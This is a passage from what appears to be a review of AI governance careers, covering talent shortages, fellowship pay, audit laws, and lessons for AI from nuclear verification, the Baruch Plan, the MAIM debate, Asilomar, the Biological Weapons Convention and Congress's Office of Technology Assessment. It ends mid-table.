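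She lists several other shortages across AI safety as a whole. Research managers are particularly hard to find, even though a good one needn't be a great researcher. Organisations also struggle to hire heads of operations and chiefs of staff, because most candidates are either committed but junior, or senior but not especially interested in AI risk. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They don't have enough time to review proposals, which indirectly limits the number of jobs, because a new organisation can't hire until someone approves its funding.

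### Does the pipeline train too many researchers?

Most fellowships train researchers, which seems odd if managers and organisers are so scarce. Zurek thinks the field trains too few generalists, and some people who have studied the training pipeline go further and blame it for the shortage.

They argue that most fellowships select for research ability, so someone who is average at research but superb at running things doesn't get in. Fellowships are also where people learn how the field thinks, meet future employers and prove that they care about the problem. Without one, the organiser looks like an outsider when a management job comes up. The job goes to a researcher who did well in a fellowship, whose management skills may be second to their research skills. Younger people notice who gets hired and conclude that they should try to become researchers.

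Employers can reasonably reply that it is easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager the technical background. An organisation can give a researcher feedback while they lead a small team, then a larger one. An experienced manager would need years of mathematics and programming to judge which technical projects deserve priority. The argument seems mostly right for a laboratory or a model-testing group.

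The reply works less well for governance. A director of a policy think tank has to understand AI, but doesn't need to train models, and may gain more from ten years in Parliament than from a research fellowship. The reply also doesn't explain why a head of finance should come through a research programme. Zurek says that organisations tend to hire from outside the field for jobs like finance, but want somebody who already knows the field for posts such as programme manager.

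Zurek also claimed that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, apart from the organisers of effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings them together and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. Another reader still found the claim astounding, and pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have recruited and organised people for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has about four million members. Perhaps the field wasn't looking in the right places. The second reader seems to have the stronger argument. A trade union organiser would have to learn about AI, but it isn't clear that this would take longer than it takes a computer science student to learn to organise.

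Employers and trainers have started to respond. GovAI, for example, has a new applied track, and MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026.

### Citizenship, clearance and location

Some people can't get certain governance jobs however good they are. A government may reserve a post for its own citizens or require a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material after a background check. Zurek says that people working on American policy usually have to live in Washington, or at least spend a lot of time there, and that people working on EU policy will probably need to be in Brussels.

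Training programmes also have limited places and eligibility rules. CBAI's fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, covers technical and governance research, has up to 15 places, and requires a US work permit. It accepts the temporary permits that let foreign students work, so a Nigerian student at an American university might qualify, but one in Lagos would not. GovAI's Washington fellowship has a similar rule.

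A reader of Zurek's review complained that people in the field usually mean talent in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, when they talk about talent, and that the very few openings that accepted applicants from anywhere were for technical people. This is one person's experience, and remote courses are an exception, but it fits the rest of the evidence. An engineer can test a model from almost any country, but governance research depends more on access to officials, and the officials these programmes most want to reach are in a few capitals.

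For someone outside those places, a research post at a British or European institution that sponsors visas is probably more realistic than a job in the US government. They could also work on their own country's AI policy, where citizenship is an advantage and there are probably fewer competitors. How much that reduces existential risk depends on the country. Governments of countries that host large data centres or make parts for chips have some influence over how companies develop AI, while others may have influence only through international negotiations.

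### Pay

Training fellowships generally pay enough to live on while they last. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley offered the highest monthly pay of three programmes that advertised for 2026. MATS paid less in cash but covered housing, and Pivotal advertised a pay range for its *AI Safety Research Fellow* position. All three take people working on governance as well as technical researchers.

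| Programme | Length | Pay | Equivalent per year | Also provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation (Astra) | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $100,800 | Research budget of about $15,000 a month |
| MATS | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $60,000 | Housing, meals, travel, and $8,000 a month for computing |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000 in total | About £35,000 to £46,000 | Meals, and help with travel and accommodation |

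The yearly figures make the programmes comparable, but fellows earn less than that because the programmes last less than a year. Ten weeks at MATS pays about $11,500, which may also have to cover a job search of several months.

Pay rises considerably with experience, as Horizon's salaries show. But those salaries are for fixed-term posts funded by a non-profit, so they aren't a good guide to what a ministry or think tank pays its own staff. Zurek says technical jobs in AI safety typically pay better than fieldbuilding jobs, which gives people with a computer science degree another reason to stay in research.

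### Jobs that new laws create

New laws are likely to increase demand for people who can check and enforce rules, including by judging whether a company's safety tests were good enough and deciding what to do if they weren't. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026, Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, and California is due to have a register of AI auditors.

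It is hard to predict how many jobs this would create. If Illinois's audits covered only a handful of companies, a few dozen people might be able to do all of them. The skills needed are easier to predict. Homewood and colleagues' ratings suggest that few firms are good at both compliance reviews and AI, so someone who has worked on both would be valuable.

Most of these jobs will suit auditors, lawyers and engineers better than people who want to write about AI strategy. Researchers might help design the standards that auditors apply, but there are fewer of those jobs, and the work has to be done before the first audit begins. For Illinois, that means by 2028 at the latest.

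## What does the field take from research on nuclear weapons?

People who want international rules for AI often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments have feared them as a threat to civilisation and have partly restrained them. The precedent has given AI governance researchers tested ways to check whether a country keeps its promises, but it offers much less help with getting rival countries to make such promises.

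### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier sent by President Truman, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) because great powers have rarely discussed so seriously how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

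A group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted the original version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, three months earlier. They didn't think inspections would be enough, so they proposed that a UN authority own every uranium mine and run every plant that could help make a weapon. Countries would keep their power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none could seize them all if the scheme collapsed.

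The experts also hoped that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope to make the fuel very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists called this impractical soon after the report became public, and they were right.

Baruch made the plan tougher on the Soviet Union. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with atomic bombs. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that Washington was asking them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

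The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that had the opposite flaw. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would set its own penalties for cheating. Since only the Americans had bombs, they would have had to disarm first and trust everybody else. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

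Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several fatal problems. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. More goodwill might not have solved another problem, which was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. AI has a version of this problem, since an inspector who can see exactly what a data centre is doing may also be able to steal the model.

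The scientists' role matters most for somebody choosing a career. Their fame let them write the basis of official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, but they had little control over what politicians did with it. Oppenheimer made such a bad impression on Truman at their first private meeting that the president kept him away from policy. Many other scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying over who should control atomic energy at home. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to be politically savvy, but they doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think that would have taken a much bigger change, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and having a more accommodating successor.

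Writers have drawn different lessons from the same failed negotiation. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI treaties, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends designing agreements that make giving it up easier. Both readings fit the facts, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is one case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs and responded to events than on the final vote.

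### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The UN commission closed in 1952. In 1957 governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which owns no mines and runs no reactors. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker asked how these inspections work and whether something similar could work for AI. Baker was then at Stanford and did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

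A country first has to declare how much nuclear material it has and where. This helps even if the declaration is false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, typically every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon. They count and weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and leave seals and cameras behind so they don't have to measure everything again next time.

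Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one weapon. A government that wanted a bomb could empty four containers, or it could take 100 g from each of 80. Inspectors can catch the first method by quickly weighing every container. A missing 100 g is harder to notice, so they also pick some containers at random and measure those precisely. If 80 containers (8%) are short, a random sample of 28 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.92²⁸ ≈ 0.90). The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

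Baker found no case in about 50 years of a country trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under these safeguards. Secret sites were the weak point. Iraq nearly built a bomb in the early 1990s, using buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The people who negotiated the original inspections had expected intelligence agencies to find hidden sites and thought countries would never accept a wider search.

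After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements called Additional Protocols. These let inspectors ask for access to nearly any place in a country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker found no major failure under the stronger agreements, but only Iran is known to have seriously tested them. No country has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty, although North Korea withdrew and then built them.

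Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to decide what to do about it. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the system has failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

### From plutonium to AI chips

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. The materials are also rare and give off radiation, so they are unusually easy to track. The closest equivalent in AI is specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and, according to CyberScoop, only a handful of companies make the best ones. The other main inputs, data and algorithms, are almost impossible to control.

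In his 2023 report, Baker imagined chips with a built-in log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had tampered with them. His rough calculations suggest this would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less (the IAEA's verification budget was around $150 million in 2022). He thought the foreseeable obstacles could become no greater than those nuclear negotiators had dealt with before, but only after a lot of preparation. Engineers would need to find ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' secrets. Governments would also need to start with a limited system they could expand later, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

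Baker later moved to RAND, where he and his co-authors took the idea much further. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from the IAEA's own framework and interviewed 18 experts to look for mistakes. They divided the inspector's job into four tasks:

| What the inspector must establish | Nuclear method | Possible method for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration is accurate | Count, weigh and sample containers | Repeat parts of a declared training run and compare the results |
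| Declared items meet the rules | Test how enriched the uranium is | Run agreed safety tests on the declared models |
| Nothing is missing from known sites | Compare the material on site with the accounts | Compare declared computing with what the chips could have done |
| There are no secret sites | Intelligence tips, satellite images, traces of material | Intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews with staff |

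A cheat would choose whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

The third task shows how closely the method follows nuclear accounting. If a data centre's chip count and electricity use imply that it did 100 units of computing last month, but the owner declared only 60, the inspector has to find out what the other 40 were for. The owner might also have inflated the 60 to hide something, so the inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work on a small, trusted set of computers.

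Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could each, in principle, cover all four tasks. Three rely on equipment, such as security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying. Governments could start using the people-based methods fairly soon, but a state might defeat them by picking loyal staff and keeping the number of accomplices small. A determined state could probably get around the equipment too, until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and their report is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

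It is also unclear what the inspectors should measure. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. As with companies' safety frameworks, keeping to a limit on computing power wouldn't prove that the limit was strict enough. Baker and colleagues treat the design of good rules as a separate problem. It may well be the harder problem, because 8 kg of plutonium has roughly the same significance in every country and every decade, while a given amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year.

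### Would an IAEA for AI work?

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect and restrict AI projects. Their proposal leaves out the agency's other job, which is to help countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming, an idea President Eisenhower put to the United Nations in 1953. Law and Ho discuss what AI governance can learn from this dual mission to promote and control a technology.

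The double mission is a bargain in which countries give up the bomb in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to find when such a bargain could prevent a race. In the model, two rivals are developing a risky technology. Whoever deploys it gets most of the benefit, but everyone shares the danger. The leader can offer to share other discoveries if the laggard stays out of the dangerous area. Nobody enforces the deal, so each side keeps it only as long as it expects to gain more from it than from cheating and restarting the race.

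Stafford and Trager found that when the rewards for being first are high, the deal can work only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard just behind the leader would rather try to win, while one far behind doesn't worry the leader enough for it to make the offer. A country whose lead in AI is shrinking may therefore have only a few years when making the offer would be useful.

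The bargain also requires the leader to have something to share that doesn't help with the dangerous technology. That was hard with nuclear power. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate about the system built around the IAEA. It could be harder with AI. A leader could probably share a finished tool for diagnosing cancer fairly safely, but if the leader taught a rival how to train such tools more efficiently, the rival could use the same methods to train almost any AI system.

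*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares three options: preventing more countries from getting the technology (non-proliferation), setting verified limits for everyone, and giving an international body a monopoly. The monopoly is close to what Oppenheimer's group wanted in 1946. The paper tentatively favours non-proliferation as the foundation, though it might work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. It also reports no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious objection to the more ambitious proposals. Countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty could often rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, but it isn't obvious what a major power would use instead of advanced AI.

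### Did nuclear scholars change policy?

The best-known argument that researchers shaped nuclear policy comes from the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*. He studied the American strategists and scientists who worked out the modern theory of arms control around 1960, at places such as RAND, Harvard and MIT. Adler called them an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and carry them into policy. Whether he was right matters to AI governance researchers because they are trying to influence policy in much the same way.

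The group's central idea was that enemies could make each other safer without disarming. Its most surprising application was to missile defence, which the strategists concluded both sides should limit. If two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each and one can shoot down 100, its defence is almost useless against a full attack. But if that country strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's missiles, it can stop the 100 that come back. A defensive system can therefore make a first strike more tempting, and it gives the other side a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm the defence.

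Adler traced how this idea spread. Some members of the group joined the Kennedy administration or advised it, and others explained their thinking to Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would fuel the arms race. Kosygin was indignant because he thought it plainly moral for a country to defend itself. But five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

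It is harder to show that the treaty depended on the strategists. Missile defences were expensive and didn't work very well. The Soviets had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better system, and the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American one in 1969. The two governments might have reached an agreement without arms-control theory, just to save money. The 1972 agreements also let both sides put several warheads on one missile, which many of the same experts thought dangerous. The governments seem to have followed the strategists' advice mainly when they already had other reasons to do so.

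The experts still mattered, because a government can save money in several ways, and the theory gave both sides a reason to think that a treaty would make them safer as well as richer. Oppenheimer's group in 1946 was more famous and wrote a more detailed plan, but it asked both countries to give up the weapon they most wanted, while the strategists of 1960 let them keep it. An AI governance researcher might therefore have more influence with a modest proposal that rivals could accept for selfish reasons than with a complete plan for safety.

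Even then, the effect may not be permanent. The treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and owned the technology for decades, while private companies lead the development of AI. This difference matters less for inspection, because nuclear inspectors already visit privately owned power stations. When some countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the countries with nuclear weapons volunteered to have their own commercial plants inspected too. The difference matters more when governments set and enforce rules. In 1946 the US president could decide what to do with every atomic bomb in the world, but a president today would have to make companies follow an agreement that could cost them billions, and would depend on the companies'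 staff to explain the technology.

Civilian uses make AI harder to restrict than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Nobody knew then whether nuclear power would be worth much, so a country that gave it up lost only a possible benefit. Businesses everywhere already use AI, often on the same kinds of chips that could train a dangerous model, so an inspection that interrupts a data centre could also interrupt a bank or a hospital.

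The most damaging difference is probably that software can be copied. Each kilogram of plutonium takes a large plant to produce, but a finished AI model is a file. If a thief copies it, inspectors who count chips can no longer contain it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, and most of these methods could miss somebody running a stolen model on a small scale. A treaty that controls who can make dangerous models by tracking chips would also need very good protection against theft to control who can use them.

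Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it gives up little by agreeing to a limit. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The danger from AI is also harder to see. Everyone who negotiated in 1946 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, while the argument that people could lose control of an AI system still depends partly on theory.

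These differences weaken some of the borrowed ideas more than others. An inspector can randomly sample chips as well as plutonium, whoever owns them. The political bargains are harder to apply to AI, because they worked when restraint meant giving up little or when both sides already had enough weapons.

### The dispute over "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, borrows from nuclear deterrence rather than arms control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The paper argues that a country with sole control of a superintelligent AI could dominate all the others. Its rivals would therefore spy on the project and sabotage it if it seemed close to success, first with cyberattacks and as a last resort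 by bombing data centres. Since every government can foresee this, the paper argues, none should try to gain sole control.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which countries hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage their projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. The paper also calls for governments to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, much as they try to do with uranium.

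Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, defence scholars at RAND, doubted that MAIM was comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, based on what it believes about a rival's research. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also raised the practical concerns that a government might not know how close its rival was and couldn't be sure that sabotage would stop the project for long. Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has never needed certainty, and that a government may hold back simply because its rivals might be watching.

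The early nuclear years are a better test than the later Cold War because the United States faced almost exactly this choice in those early years. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals and well-known writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe studied why the United States didn't attack. The Americans had poor intelligence about the Soviet project and overestimated their own lead. The Soviet plants were scattered, the public was tired of war, and the US had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Officials also expected that even a limited strike would start a general war in Europe.

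Most of these reasons would apply to two nuclear-armed rivals racing to build AI, and the risk of escalation would be much greater. Israel did bomb a building in Syria that the IAEA later concluded had very likely been a secret nuclear reactor, but Syria couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. So MAIM seems a plausible description of what a strong country might do to a weaker one, but a much less reliable way to keep the peace between the United States and China.

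The dispute also exposes a problem for people who prefer treaties, because inspectors and saboteurs both need to know where the large data centres are. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make it harder for inspectors to verify an agreement. The Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons in 1946. It and the United States did eventually tell each other where their missile bases were, but by then each had enough missiles to survive an attack on some of them.

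### People and money

Some people now work in both fields, or move from one to the other. 80,000 Hours includes nuclear weapons safety and security on the same list of top careers as AI policy research. GovAI's new Research Scholars in 2025 included Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction. She had earlier run a project on nuclear issues at a Washington think tank. She brings government experience, which AI governance employers find scarce. Hers is only one appointment, but it shows that a nuclear expert can enter the field without starting again as a student.

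Money has been harder to find for nuclear work. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear security work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final round of grants. Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's main donors, later started a fund for nuclear weapons policy and hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation. By 80,000 Hours' reasoning, losing a big funder makes nuclear work more neglected, so an extra person might do more good there. The loss also means fewer salaries, so a young researcher who cares about both risks may find it easier to get paid to study AI.

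Other researchers study how AI and nuclear weapons interact. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, for example, have examined how AI could affect the systems that armed forces use to detect a missile attack and pass on orders. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, but a false alarm from a trusted system could be catastrophic. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and it is hard to see how an inspector could find out which software a general had consulted before a decision.

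## What does it take from the governance of other technologies?

When governments first tried to control nuclear weapons, two bombs had already shown the danger. People who make rules for a new technology usually know much less. David Collingridge described their problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Preventing harm from a technology requires knowing what the harm will be and being able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge is missing because a young technology is still changing and its effects appear only once people use it widely. By then, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

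The internet's designers, for example, built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines connected to it. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. Researchers had warned about weak computer security for years, but according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), policymakers responded to individual incidents and did not change the network's underlying structure. Its weaknesses were built in by the time the internet became a commercial network.

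The dilemma makes early research attractive, since it is a cheap way to learn about a danger while change is still easy. If the danger never appears, the loss is a few years' salary. Early rules are riskier because a government may be stuck with a bad guess for decades. For example, a legislator who based rules for advanced AI on the most impressive systems of 2016 would have written them for programs that played board games.

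Waiting is also risky, because AI could improve suddenly and leave no time to prepare. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. Biologists had done something similar a few years before he wrote his book.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from E. coli, a common gut bacterium. The group planned to put this recombinant DNA into living bacteria next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, thought this could be dangerous, so Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy was slow to respond, according to Baltimore (2022), so Berg called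 a few people and formed a committee himself.

In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to stop certain experiments. It couldn't force anyone to stop, but everyone seems to have complied. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, journalists and scientists from a few companies. The organisers doubted that the meeting would reach any agreement. On the last night, a law professor told the scientists what they might be liable for if their work hurt somebody. This frightened them, and the next day they overwhelmingly backed a set of recommendations.

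They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter precautions at each level, and put off a few that seemed too dangerous to do at all. The precautions included physical barriers and weakened bacteria that supposedly couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then required its grantees to follow the resulting guidelines. As evidence accumulated that the research was fairly safe, the NIH relaxed the guidelines.

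The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wanted to know whether this story was true and what it implied for AI. Grace (2015) confirmed most of it in *The Asilomar Conference*. Informal pressure among scientists had worked surprisingly well. Even companies, which the guidelines didn't bind, followed them more rigorously than most universities.

But the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against real ones. The weakened bacteria were hardier than the scientists believed. Katja Grace also points out that a moderate precaution can be nearly useless against an extreme risk. Suppose organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. This halves the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays the disaster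 by about a month.

Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead, and the organisers gave little attention to dangers more than about five years away. Asilomar shows that experts can respond quickly to an immediate danger, but it doesn't support AI governance researchers' bet in 2017 that work done many years early would be useful.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

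Critics have long complained that the scientists made a decision for everybody else. The organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda and invited few experts in public health or the environment. They tried to avoid a vote on their statement, and edited it after the participants had insisted on voting. The scientists also had a motive to act before anyone else did. One participant told Michigan Public (2025) that lawyers at the meeting warned that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if scientists weren't careful.

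Scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work. This is a good reason to be wary of letting an AI company be the only judge of whether its model is safe.

Berg defended the process by arguing that the journalists' presence earned the public's trust, and that the meeting succeeded because it dealt only with scientific questions. If he is right about the second point, the meeting is a limited model for AI governance, which also involves questions that aren't scientific, such as who should own a powerful AI system. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that this invitation-only conference repeated some of the faults of the original meeting.

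The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a recombinant DNA laboratory in 1976. The city set up a review board that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards much like the scientists' own. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recommends similar citizens' assemblies for AI, and credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry that now surrounds the university. The rules evidently didn't drive the industry away, but Harvard and MIT were already there, so it might have come anyway. The better argument for the board is that it gave residents a say without hindering the research much.

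### A treaty without inspectors

Biological warfare already had its own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union was one of the first to sign.

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention didn't create an inspectorate. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also allows work with dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes, and the same equipment can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb, so an inspector would often have had to judge what a laboratory intended.

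The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Countries later negotiated over adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

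The natural lesson for AI is that a ban without verification can hide an arms race. Researchers who study military AI have mostly avoided proposing broad bans. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, found that they tend to propose limits on specific capabilities that rivals would want to restrict and could verify. Where verification isn't possible, they fall back on shared norms and openness between armed forces.

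It isn't clear, however, that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections for decades, so the alternative to a weak treaty may have been no treaty. Most countries seem to have kept their promise, and the treaty helped make biological weapons something governments deny having. Large AI training runs, which need thousands of chips, should be easier to find than a germ laboratory. The lesson applies more directly to small AI projects and to rules about what a model is for, because an inspector would find a model's purpose as hard to judge as a vaccine plant's.

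### Congress's technology advisers

The United States once had a government agency whose work resembled AI governance research. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to warn it early about the likely benefits and harms of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congressional committees requested the studies, and a bipartisan board of senators and representatives oversaw them. OTA's staff set out the technical facts and the options but didn't recommend a policy.

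The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced nearly 800 reports in 23 years, or about 35 a year, on subjects from energy and medicine to space and telecommunications. According to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* in The Scientist, a report only occasionally had a clear, identifiable effect on Congress. At the end, OTA had about 200 staff and cost $22 million a year. GovAI spent about half as much in 2025, and less than half after adjusting for 30 years of inflation.

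Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending. They closed OTA in September 1995, the first of several agencies they wanted to eliminate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Opponents said its work duplicated what other congressional offices and the National Academy of Sciences could do. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, defended it, and in *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) he thanked the staff for their objective and thorough analysis. John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, thought that no one treated it as their own because it belonged to everyone.

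OTA's history is worrying for AI governance researchers because the agency did roughly what they hope to do, with official access, and still couldn't convince enough legislators that they needed it. Its neutrality made its work credible to both parties, but also gave neither much reason to defend it. Researchers at a think tank can recommend a policy and find allies who want it, but doing so makes them look partisan.

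The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is only weak evidence that its reports were useless, since the majority party wanted to cut Congress's own budget first and may have closed the office for that reason. Congress also seems to have missed some of OTA's work, because it has built up technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office since 2002. And Congress could abolish OTA with a single budget vote, whereas AI governance researchers work for many employers in several countries.

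### How to test a historical analogy

These cases all differ from AI in many ways, so pointing out another difference doesn't settle much. *Analysis of key AI analogies* claims that, across more than 50 features that matter for governance, no precedent closely matches AI. It is more useful to ask which features of the old case produced its result, then check whether AI shares them. Where AI lacks one, the researcher works out what would have to be true for the lesson to apply anyway.

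In October 2026, for example, NPR's Planet Money looked for a way out of the race between AI companies, none of which wants to slow down unless the others do. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) presents the biologists at Asilomar as having "solved a similar conundrum". Grace's study suggests what made their pause possible.

| What helped in 1974 and 1975 | AI in 2026 | What would have to be true |
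|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists in the field called for the pause | Heads of AI companies and many of their staff support slowing down or preparing to | Mostly true already |
| Waiting cost a few months' delay to some experiments | Rivals have invested hundreds of billions of dollars | A pause is short or narrow, or costs every rival about the same |
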